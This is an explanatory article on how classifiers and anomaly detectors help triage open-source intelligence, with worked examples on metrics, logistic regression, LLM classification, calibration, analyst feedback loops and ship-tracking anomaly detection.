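# Machine classification and anomaly detection in intelligence analysis

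## From open sources to an analyst's queue

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as newspapers, broadcasts, social media posts, company registers, shipping records and commercial satellite images. Intelligence services produce it, as do police forces that look for drug sales on online marketplaces, companies that watch hacker forums for threats to their networks, and journalists who investigate war crimes. These groups can collect far more than they can read, and many use machine learning for triage, which means deciding which items a person will examine and in what order.

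Intelligence analysis commonly uses two kinds of model. A classifier assigns an item to one of a set of defined categories, usually with a score. An anomaly detector scores how far an item departs from what is normal in the data. Either can do well in a test and still be of little help to an analyst, partly because the items an analyst wants are usually rare, and partly because people still have to gather the material beforehand, then check it afterwards and decide what it means.

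### Who produces it, and why nobody can read it all

The US intelligence community defines OSINT more narrowly than everyday usage does. According to *The INT of First Resort*, the 2024–2026 strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, OSINT must also address "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". A newspaper article therefore becomes intelligence only when it bears on a question that somebody has asked.

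American OSINT dates back to 1941 and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which the government valued largely for its translations of the foreign press. The Open Source Enterprise now does most of the work, and has moved repeatedly within the CIA and ODNI, as CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* recounts. The CIA's director is formally responsible for OSINT across all 18 organisations of the intelligence community. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) set up an integration centre that also coordinates OSINT across the Defense Department. Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026) reported the integration centre's merger with the agency's centre for exploiting captured media.

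An analyst who gives each article two minutes gets through 240 in an eight-hour day and needs more than four days for a thousand, which is a small collection. In the foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), British intelligence officials wrote of the risk of "drowning in data". GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reported that William Adkins, deputy head of the office that runs American spy satellites, told a conference in August 2026 that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this". In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, says its data could triple over five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites enter service. Much of this testimony concerns secret collection, but open sources, which ODNI describes as expanding "at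 breakneck speed", present the same difficulty.

### The path of one article

Suppose a team wants to know whether anyone is sabotaging the Polish electricity grid, and a small-town Polish news site publishes a short article about a substation fire. The team's question starts what intelligence services call the intelligence cycle. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, divides the cycle into direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. Most machine sorting happens during processing.

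*Collection* comes first. Software visits a list of sites at intervals and saves each new text with its address and the time. If the town's news site is not on the list, no later step can recover the article, and a test that starts from a finished dataset will not detect the omission.

The next step is *removal of duplicates*. Once a news agency picks up the story, forty outlets may carry nearly the same text. Software compares the texts and either keeps one copy or groups them. Otherwise a reviewer reads about the same fire forty times and may mistake the copies for forty separate confirmations. Careless removal can also lose information, since one copy may include a detail the others lack, such as a cut fence.

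*Translation* turns the Polish into a language the team can read. If the software renders "podpalenie" (arson) as "fire", any model that works on the English text has no indication that the fire was set deliberately.

A model then scores the article. A classifier trained on labelled examples might give it 0.87 for the category "attack on energy infrastructure". An anomaly detector doesn't need such a category. It might compare the day's number of power-cut reports from the district with the usual number, and give a high score if there are twelve reports when two are normal. A storm would cause the same jump, so the team can tell from the score that something is unusual, but not whether it matters.

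The team also sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item for a person to review. *Ranking* then orders the flagged items by score, either alone or combined with factors such as the article's age and its publisher's record. In practice, the threshold depends heavily on staffing, because a team that can read a hundred articles has little use for a setting that flags five hundred.

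The remaining steps are slower. In *human review*, someone opens the article and decides whether it is relevant to the question. *Verification* means finding out who published the story first, whether the photograph shows that substation, and whether the fire service or the grid operator confirms the account. The fire belongs in a *report*, with its sources, only after these checks. Federal News Network described a December 2024 ODNI standard on how American intelligence products must cite public and commercial information.

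### What agencies had automated by 2026

Officials describe some of these steps in much more detail than others, and they mix tools already in use with tools they hope to have. Translation tools are already in use. Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in a May 2026 lecture that the agency was embedding the newest AI models in its operations to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks" (full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, 2026). The CIA's roughly 300 AI projects in 2025 also covered translation, along with data processing, though The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes them as tests.

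The clearest examples of automated scoring involve images. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017, and NGA took over its imagery work in 2023. Maven detects and identifies objects in pictures and video and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Another NGA programme, ASPEN, is meant to monitor known behaviour at known locations and to search for unknown behaviour at unknown locations. These tasks roughly correspond to classification and anomaly detection. NGA lists the improvement of Maven's models to match or exceed human performance as one of the project's benefits, but gives no figures.

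For other material, officials mostly describe triage as something AI will do in the future. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". In April, Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had promised AI "coworkers" that would sift material and flag trends for analysts. These plans probably concern newer, more capable models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told the August conference that the agency had used AI for decades, so it presumably already runs older sorting software.

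The DIA's director said AI had cut the time analysts need to find information from several hours to a few minutes, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The USA is building a digital intelligence network*. But the director treated automatic verification of commercial data as still to come.

AI is also starting to produce the finished intelligence at the end of the chain. Ellis said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that AI generated it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved. Some NGA products were already going out without human review by June 2025. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that they carried a standard notice telling commanders that the content "has not been touched by human hands".

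None of these officials explained how their agency removes duplicates or orders the queue, and none gave an error rate. Several insisted that people make the final decision. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said this most directly in CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026): "only people can decide which path to follow". If he is right, much depends on which material reaches those people.

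### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the team working on the Polish grid collects 1,000 articles in a week, and 50 of them are relevant to its question. The classifier flags 100 articles, and 40 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are relevant, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of relevant items that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

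Two measures of error are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant items that the system flags, here 60 of 950, or about 6.3%. The false-alarm share, which some studies call the "false alarm rate", is the share of flags that are wrong, here 60%. Both are based on the same 60 mistakes, but they differ so much because irrelevant articles outnumber relevant ones by nineteen to one. Bayes' rule gives the general relation.

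F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by excelling at only one. A system that flagged all 1,000 articles would have 100% recall and 5% precision. Their ordinary average is 52.5%, but the F1 score is below 10%.

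Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much less informative here. The classifier handled 40 relevant and 890 irrelevant articles correctly, for an accuracy of 93%. A system that flagged nothing would reach 95%, because it would get all 950 irrelevant articles right.

A reviewer who picked 100 of the articles at random would find about five relevant ones. The classifier's queue of 100 contains 40, an eightfold gain for this reader, even though a precision of 40% sounds low. The classifier also misses ten relevant articles, which nobody will open. That may be tolerable for a weekly summary of events, but a team that is supposed to give warning of an attack may have needed one of those ten.

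Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a stricter setting yields 50 flags, 30 of them correct. Precision rises to 60% and recall falls to 60%. Both F1 and accuracy improve, to 0.60 and 96%, even though the stricter setting leaves 20 relevant articles unread instead of ten. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a team that worries more about missed articles than wasted reading has no reason to accept that weighting.

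All these figures depend on ground truth, the labels that the testers treat as correct. People usually assign these labels by hand after reading the articles, and they may disagree over a case such as a fire whose cause the police have not yet established. In daily use, most of the material has no labels. Reviewers can estimate the system's precision by reading the articles it flags, but to estimate its recall, someone must also read articles it did not flag. A random sample of 90 of those 900 would contain, on average, only one of the ten misses. A team can therefore know fairly well how much of its queue is irrelevant but have only a vague idea of how many relevant articles the system missed.

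### The label, the item and the judgement

Even perfect labels would let evaluators check only whether the classifier put each article in the right category. They would need separate tests for whether the article is useful to the investigation and whether the team reaches a better conclusion than it would have without the tool.

An article can be correctly labeled and still be of no use to the team. The classifier may rightly file a story under "attack on energy infrastructure" when the story retells an incident from last year that the team already knows about. An article outside the category can also be useful. A classifier would be right to leave out a notice that the grid operator is urgently buying replacement transformers, since it describes no attack, but the team could use it to judge how bad the damage was. ODNI's definition makes usefulness the criterion, because the information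 has to address a specific requirement or gap. Test datasets mostly record categories, because an article's category is the same for every user, while its usefulness depends on what a particular team already knows.

The effect on the final judgement is even harder to predict. A good queue may save hours that the team then spends on verification, but it may also mislead them. If the classifier passes on articles that hint at arson and holds back those about faulty wiring, the analysts lose sight of how often substations burn for ordinary reasons. They may then mistake a normal month's fires for an arson campaign, even if each flag is correct and useful.

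In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND study, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) judged AI systems by what they contribute to intelligence work as well as by the usual metrics. They added that evaluation has to continue after deployment because the world around the system keeps changing. The most direct way to measure a tool's effect on judgement is a randomised trial in which some people work with the tool and others without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about such trials and found methodological difficulties at every stage from design onwards. A trial of judgement is harder to arrange than a test of a classifier, which one researcher with a labelled dataset can run in an afternoon. The trial needs trained analysts, realistic tasks and questions to which the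 organisers know the true answers. In intelligence, those answers may take years to come out, if they ever do.

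## How classifiers sort text and images

Suppose a company's security team wants to find public forum posts in which people plan or sell attacks on computer systems. It could write rules by hand, such as one that flags any post containing "exploit" but not "game". Such rules take few resources and are easy to explain. However, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that they can break when the data change, and that people find it hard to allow for all the ways words interact. Most classifiers therefore derive their rules from examples that people have already sorted.

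### From a category to a threshold

The team first defines the category. "Malicious hacking" is too loose, since two readers may disagree about whether it covers a student's question about how a famous virus worked. A better definition is "a post that offers, requests or explains a way to break into a system without its owner's permission", but the team must still decide how to label a news story about a break-in. It records these decisions in a written guide.

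People then use the guide to label examples. If one post in a hundred is relevant, a random sample of a thousand will contain only about ten, so teams often look for more with keyword searches or on known hacking forums. This saves a lot of labour, but it fills the training set with the kind of post that a keyword search can already find. The team also keeps some labelled posts out of training, one set for choosing the threshold and another for the final test, because a model can score well on its training examples but poorly on new ones.

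Next, software turns each post into numbers, called features. The simplest method, called a "bag of words", counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), reduces the count for words that occur in many documents, so "rootkit" gets much more weight than "the".

A training program fits the model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The team chooses the threshold last. Textbooks commonly use 0.5, but the team can choose another value.

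### Scoring one post by hand

Logistic regression is the simplest widely used model of this kind. Each word has a weight, positive if the word suggests that a post belongs in the category and negative if it suggests the opposite. The model multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. Take this invented post: "Selling exploit for game server. Exploit dumps every password." Suppose training has produced the weights below and every other word has a weight of zero.

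| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploit | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| password | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| server | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| game | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| (bias) | | | −3.0 |
| Sum, z | | | 0.4 |

The sum can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

The system flags the post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The word "game" keeps the score below 0.8, since without it z would be 1.6 and the score 0.83.

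Training finds the weights by making many small corrections. Suppose a person has labelled this post as relevant, so the ideal score is 1 and the error is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The program changes each weight by the product of the error, the word's count and a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "exploit" rises by 0.1 × 0.40 × 2 = 0.08, to 1.68. The weights of the three other words and the bias each rise by 0.04. The same post now scores 0.67. The program repeats this over all the labelled posts, usually many times. The word "game" keeps its negative weight only if it appears mostly in irrelevant posts.

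This small example makes the model's weaknesses easy to see. The post "I can get you into the hospital's network tonight, payment up front" contains none of the four words, so its z is −3.0 and its score is 0.05. A real model uses thousands of words and would probably do better on this post, but it would still have trouble distinguishing an offer to sell an exploit from a report that police had arrested someone for selling one.

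### A system from 2016

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US Defense Department, built a system of this type to find discussions of hacking. In *Finding Malicious Cyber Discussions in Social Media*, Lippmann, Campbell and colleagues (2016) used about 200,000 documents from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, about 59,000 from Reddit, and the tweets of 627 Twitter users. Each document was a whole discussion from Stack Exchange or Reddit, or one Twitter user's collected tweets.

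The researchers assigned labels by topic or user instead of reading all the material. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, they labeled discussions "cyber" if they came under topics such as malware or reverse engineering, and "noncyber" if they came under topics such as astronomy or beer. On Twitter, the cyber class consisted of 127 users whom the researchers had identified as experts, and the other class consisted of 500 users picked at random. Because these labels marked subject rather than intent, the classifiers probably learned to find discussion of computer security in general, despite the paper's title. An analyst would still have had to separate attackers from defenders.

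The software removed usernames, hashtags and thread titles, reduced words to their stems, and computed TF-IDF features for single words. The main comparisons used logistic regression to score documents. For a baseline, the researchers counted how often 200 keywords and phrases chosen by trained linguists occurred in a document, then divided by the document's length.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the keyword system missed roughly 60% of the cyber documents on Stack Exchange, while the logistic regression model missed fewer than 10%. Many of the keyword system's mistakes came from single words out of context, such as "infected" in a discussion of bacteria. The logistic regression model gave a high score only when many security words occurred together, and it had negative weights for words like "chord", "voltage" and "God".

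Ordinary, irrelevant material was surprisingly valuable for training. On Twitter, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, the miss rate fell from 40% to 6% when the researchers trained with 500 noncyber users instead of 100, and to 2% when they used more tweets from each user. On Reddit, the model met its target only on discussions of more than about 200 words, which limits its use for sorting single short posts.

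In one test, Lippmann and colleagues trained a model only on documents from before April 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public. The word "Heartbleed" therefore had no weight. The model still found 86% of the 106 Stack Exchange threads about the flaw, while the keyword system found 5%. People discussing Heartbleed also used older words, such as "SSL" and "overflow", that already had weights. An attack that people discussed in entirely new terms would be harder to find.

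The laboratory had two uses in mind. In one, an analyst already has a list of forums or users, and the classifier ranks their discussions so that the analyst can start with those most likely to be about cyber topics. In the other, the analyst is looking for new forums, and the classifier ranks whole forums by how many high-scoring discussions they contain. The second is harder because the search covers much more unrelated material. The researchers calculated that if 1% of the incoming documents were about cyber topics, 50% to 80% of the documents reaching the analyst would be about them. However, they assumed that someone had already selected sources in which at least 1% of the documents were about cyber topics.

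### Fine-tuned language models

Single-word features have some weaknesses on forums. Forum users misspell words and use jargon, which made standard language-processing tools unusable on their posts, according to *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums*. *EUREKHA* (2024), which looks for the most important hackers on such forums, criticises bag-of-words and other shallow methods for losing much of the meaning in a user's posts.

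Researchers have largely replaced hand-designed features with ones that a neural network learns. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example for classification. Google first trained it to predict missing words in a huge amount of unlabelled text. The resulting model turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on each word's context, so "exploit" produces different numbers next to "speedrun" than next to "root access". To make a classifier, a team adds a final scoring layer, which is more or less the logistic regression described above, and then fine-tunes the model by training the whole network further on the team's own labelled examples.

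Fine-tuned models are small by current standards and cheap to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three models of the BERT family with two large language models (LLMs), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories. The fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the LLMs, and often more accurate, while their cost and response time were ten to a hundred times lower. The test favoured the fine-tuned models because they had between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled training examples, which very few intelligence teams will have for a new question, and because stronger LLMs have since replaced the two tested.

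### Written definitions in place of labels

An LLM can classify without task-specific training. The team puts its definition of the category into a prompt, adds the post, and asks for an answer. If the question changes, the team can rewrite the definition the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new labels and another round of training.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two reasoning models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI recommends them when a category is new or changing, when it is too subtle for a small classifier, or when there are too few examples to train one. Most new intelligence questions fit at least one of these descriptions. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning models take considerable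 time and computing power. Anyone can download the models, so an agency could run them on its own machines without sending its material to a company.

An LLM's accuracy depends a good deal on how the definition is worded. In *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (2024), an LLM coded conversations from cybercrime forums with average precision of 90% and recall of 88.2%. The paper traced some of the errors to verb tense in the prompts and to large or vague concepts. Accuracy also depends on the type of category. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted LLMs matched or beat a fine-tuned model at judging whether a text was positive or negative. But fine-tuned models beat most of the LLMs at assigning topics and genres, where the right answer depends on the particular guidelines the labellers followed.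 Applying a team's definition of "attack on energy infrastructure" is closer to assigning topics and genres, so it would be unwise to give an LLM the category's name without the team's labelling guide.

The number of labelled examples a team needs before training its own model is worthwhile varies too much between cases for the average to be a good guide. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted LLMs, but thousands on some yes-or-no tasks. It also cites a study by Zschache and Hartwig in which logistic regression on embeddings, trained on only 189 examples, was more accurate than every LLM that had only a prompt.

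Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found a similar spread with a newer kind of model. A typed decision model takes a text and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers compared Jev, a commercial model of this type released in September 2026, with DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests it never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data. A team can find out which works better for its own category by labelling a few hundred items and testing both. It needs those labels anyway to measure how well either model works.

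Many systems combine small classifiers with LLMs to reduce costs. An LLM processes its instructions again with every item, and *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) lists this among the reasons why LLMs use more energy. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything to find content about biology and self-harm, and passes only that content to a reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model classified all the survey answers, and only those where its confidence was below 0.5 went to an LLM. This gave an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using the LLM alone. The LLM was the old GPT-3.5, so the exact saving would differ today.

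In OpenAI's arrangement, the LLM receives only what the first classifier passes on, so that classifier needs very high recall. In the survey system, the risk is instead that the small model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Images

An image is already stored as numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A single pixel reveals little about what the picture shows, and the numbers for the same lorry change considerably if the photographer takes a step to the left. An image classifier therefore needs features that stay much the same despite such changes. A convolutional neural network computes features by passing small filters over the picture. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a window. The last layer converts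 the result into a score for each category.

As with text, teams rarely train an image model from scratch. They take a network already trained on millions of ordinary photographs and fine-tune it on their own labelled pictures. Labelling can be expensive. For a classifier, someone only has to mark whether each satellite image contains an aircraft. A system like the Pentagon's Maven also has to locate objects, so someone usually has to draw a box around every aircraft. Telling one type of aircraft from another may take a specialist.

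Newer models offer the same shortcut for images that prompting offers for text. Some represent pictures and sentences as embeddings in the same space, so a team can type "a burnt electrical transformer" and rank its pictures by how close they are to the phrase. Many LLMs also accept images along with written instructions. Both kinds of model are convenient for everyday objects, but a team should be more careful with radar images or rare military equipment, because the training data may contain very few examples of them.

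Image classifiers are also prone to relying on the wrong clue. If every training photograph of a damaged substation came from one news agency, the agency's watermark would predict the label perfectly. The network could then score well in testing by relying on the watermark, and no one could tell from the score alone.

### When 0.8 means 80%

A classifier's score may not be an accurate probability, even though it looks like one. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the posts scoring about 0.8 are relevant. Calibration matters when a team wants to predict how many relevant posts are in a queue, merge queues from two models, or send only the doubtful items to an LLM. It matters little if the team only reads down a ranked list until the day is over.

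To check calibration, testers sort labelled items into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If it is large, testers can often reduce it without retraining the model. Temperature scaling, for example, divides z by a constant fitted on labelled data. With a constant of 2, the earlier z of 1.6 becomes 0.8 and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.69. The scores become better calibrated, but the order of the posts stays the same.

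This check is needed even when a vendor describes its classifier as calibrated. Jev's vendor does, but Iqbal and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.095 on the tone of financial news and 0.279 on hate speech, the latter a typical gap of almost 28 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. They also cite Deußer and colleagues, who evaluated Jev on 37 datasets and found that where it was miscalibrated it was mostly overconfident, mainly on the datasets where it was least accurate. Its scores are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks. Correction with labelled data reduced the error far more than a method that needed no labels.

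Training on an artificial mixture also distorts the scores. Suppose a team trains a model on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant posts, and the model gives a new post a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of posts in daily use are relevant, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. In simulations by Iqbal and colleagues, moderate changes in category frequency did less damage than the existing miscalibration. But their tests always included the right answer among the options, while most posts in a triage queue belong to no category the team cares about.

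Fine-tuned models have an advantage here because the team can read the raw scores and correct them. Valdes Gonzalez notes that many commercial LLM services return only a label, or a measure of likelihood that isn't comparable between versions, and that the provider may change the model without involving the customer. The team can ask an LLM to give its confidence as a number, but has to test that number against labels, as it would any other score.

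### Learning from analysts' corrections

Once a classifier is in use, reviewers produce new labels every day by opening flagged items and accepting or rejecting them. Active learning directs this effort by having the software choose which items people label next. A common rule picks the posts whose scores are closest to 0.5, because confirming a score near 0 or 1 hardly changes the weights in the training step above. If a post scored 0.98 and turns out to be relevant, the error is 0.02. If it scored 0.5, the error is 25 times as large.

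The posts that are hardest for the model to classify are often hard for people too. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) applied active learning to detecting anomalies in redacted emails, a task that security analysts had done by hand. It left three problems open: how to record an expert's uncertainty about a label, how to allow for differences in skill, and how to combine the judgements of several experts.

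Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied classification in which the people learn as well as the model. Two cybersecurity experts worked with a text-classification model to sort 6,651 messages from an online hackers' forum, aiming to distinguish professional hackers from amateurs. Te'eni's group had described the method in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023). Over repeated cycles, the experts and the model each receive feedback on their classifications and adjust. The group's software for this, Fusion, was based on earlier work on drug-trafficking and hacking forums.

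Detection became more accurate over time, and so did the experts' concept maps, the diagrams they drew of how they understood the threat. By the end they described a professional through capabilities, intent and behaviour. For an intelligence team, that description may be more valuable than the gain in accuracy, since people often can't define what they are looking for at the start of an investigation. However, two experts and one forum are a narrow basis for general claims. If the experts' idea of a professional changes during the work, their early labels also follow a different definition from their late ones, and the model will train on both unless someone relabels the early messages.

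*FUSION*, the group's web page about the software, says the group believes this sort of collaboration can reduce a model's bias. That depends heavily on which items people get to correct. In the Polish grid example, reviewers would normally label only the 100 flagged articles. They would correct the 60 false positives but never open the ten relevant articles that the system missed, so nothing would teach the model to find them. If the team counted every unopened article as irrelevant, retraining would teach the model to miss more articles like those ten.

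The reviewed articles are also an unrepresentative training set. All 60 irrelevant ones looked enough like reports of attacks to score highly, so the set may lack clearly unrelated articles, such as football reports. The Lincoln Laboratory's results on Twitter, where ordinary users' tweets sharply reduced the miss rate, suggest that this absence hurts the classifier.

The model may also influence the reviewers' decisions. A tired analyst who sees a score of 0.95 may accept a doubtful post, and the next version of the model will then train on that decision as if it were correct. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) analyses such loops mathematically. Depending on the conditions, repeated retraining can settle close to the correct answers or move further from them with each round. In the paper's experiment, 1,408 people had a model's help with puzzles in which they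 had to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. A computer can work out the best answer to such a puzzle, but an intelligence team usually has no such answer to compare with and may not notice that its model is getting worse.

The usual remedy is to have people label some items the model would not have chosen. Each week, the grid team could draw 30 of the 900 unflagged articles at random and label them without seeing the model's scores. Each would get thirty times the normal weight in retraining, since it represents thirty articles. This weekly check would take about an hour, but a sample this small would turn up a missed article only about once in three weeks.

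## How anomaly detectors find unusual records

A team often has too few labelled examples to train a classifier, because the activity it wants to find is rare or previously unrecognised. It can instead build an anomaly detector by fitting a model to past data, on the assumption that nearly all of that data is normal. The detector then scores each new record by how poorly it fits the model. This requires no labelled targets, but people still choose the features and the threshold, and those choices largely determine what counts as unusual.

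Ships' position signals are a good example from open sources. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system that helps ships avoid collisions. A moving ship broadcasts its identity, position, speed and course every few seconds, and coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals. (Aircraft broadcast similar signals, which journalists have searched for spy planes.)

Suppose a refrigerated cargo ship leaves Montevideo, strays from its usual route, slows down beside a fishing vessel far from land, and later stops transmitting for 30 hours. An analyst looking for illegal fishing would want to know about this, because fishing vessels can transfer an illegal catch to such ships at sea. But all of these events could have innocent explanations.

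### Distance from the mean

The simplest detector measures how far a value lies from the average, in units of the standard deviation, which is a measure of typical spread. Suppose that on 200 earlier voyages, ships strayed from the centre of this route by 6 nautical miles on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The cargo ship strayed by 30, so its score is

z = (30 − 6) / 4 = 6

A common threshold is 3. If the distances followed a bell curve, only about one voyage in 740 would exceed it, but long detours are much more common than that on real voyages. The typical false alarm is therefore a rare but ordinary event, such as a ship avoiding a storm, joining a rescue or receiving orders to sail to another port.

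The same idea works on satellite radar images, where ships appear as bright spots on a dark sea. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) flagged a pixel as a possible vessel if its brightness exceeded μ + nσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding water. They set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the date, because the image statistics changed over time. Rocks, small islands and sea ice can also be bright. The detector missed more vessels when ships were less than a kilometre apart, probably because a bright neighbour raises μ.

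### Local density

A single average works badly when normal behaviour varies from place to place. Ships near a port may be a few hundred metres apart, while ships in mid-ocean may be 40 miles apart. Density methods compare a record only with the records most similar to it. The best known, the local outlier factor, is roughly a record's distance from its nearest neighbours divided by those neighbours' distance from their own nearest neighbours.

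Suppose the cargo ship's position during the detour is 20 miles from the five nearest positions in the past data, and those positions are typically 4 miles from their own neighbours. The ratio of the two distances is 5, so the ship is in an unusual place. On an emptier stretch of ocean, where past positions are typically 20 miles from their neighbours, the ratio would be 1.

The typical false alarm is a trivial departure from a tightly clustered group. In a narrow shipping lane where past positions are 0.2 miles apart, a ship that moves one mile aside to let another pass also gets a ratio of 5.

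### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed it in 2008, according to Wikipedia's *Isolation forest*. The program takes a random sample of records, picks a random feature, such as speed, and cuts the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest speeds. It repeats this within each part until every record is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a height limit. It builds many such trees and counts how many cuts each record needed.

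Unusual records need few cuts because they have a lot of empty space around them. Suppose nine ships are travelling at 10 to 12 knots, and the cargo ship beside the fishing vessel is moving at 2. A random cut between 2 and 12 has an 80% chance of falling between 2 and 10, which isolates the cargo ship at once. A ship in the middle of the group needs one cut just below its speed and another just above, and most cuts will miss those narrow gaps.

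The score converts the number of cuts into a value between 0 and 1:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here h(x) is the number of cuts that isolate record x in one tree, E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees, and n is the number of records in each sample. The constant c(n) is the average number of cuts to expect for a sample of that size:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

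If a tree stops at its height limit, the program adds an estimate of the remaining cuts. Teaching slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example by the method's inventors in which isolating a normal point took 12 cuts and isolating an anomaly took 4. With samples of 256 records, c is about 10.2, so averages of 12 and 4 cuts would give scores of 0.44 and 0.76.

The method is fast and needs no measure of distance, but it gives odd values equal weight whichever feature they appear in. Its typical false alarm is a data error. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 0.5% to 2% of ships' identity numbers are used by more than one vessel. If two ships share a number, their signals look like those of one ship jumping across the ocean.

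### Reconstruction error

Other detectors compress a record and then rebuild it. A neural network might reduce a track of 100 positions to ten numbers, then rebuild the track from them. With so few numbers, it can accurately rebuild only patterns that were common in training, such as straight passages and gentle turns. The anomaly score is the difference between the original and rebuilt tracks, usually the sum of the squared errors. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, does much the same without a neural network.

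The cargo ship's detour and sudden stop would probably give a large error. So would the track of a survey ship that sails back and forth in parallel lines, if the training data contained few such ships. Legitimate but rare activities like this typically cause false alarms. A very flexible network may also learn to rebuild almost any track, including suspicious ones, and so fail to flag them.

### Predicting the next signal

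A model can also learn what usually comes next in a ship's track. It might predict the ship's position ten minutes ahead, and the detector would give a high score if the ship appeared somewhere the model had given a low probability. For gaps in the track, the model predicts whether another signal will arrive.

Bernabé and colleagues built such a detector from about four billion AIS messages that Norwegian government satellites received in 2020. The model used a ship's last 25 messages to predict whether the satellites would receive another within ten minutes. The researchers could label the data automatically by checking whether a message had arrived. The system flagged a ship if the model predicted a message and none came. It raised no alarm if the model predicted that none would come, for example because no satellite was likely to be overhead.

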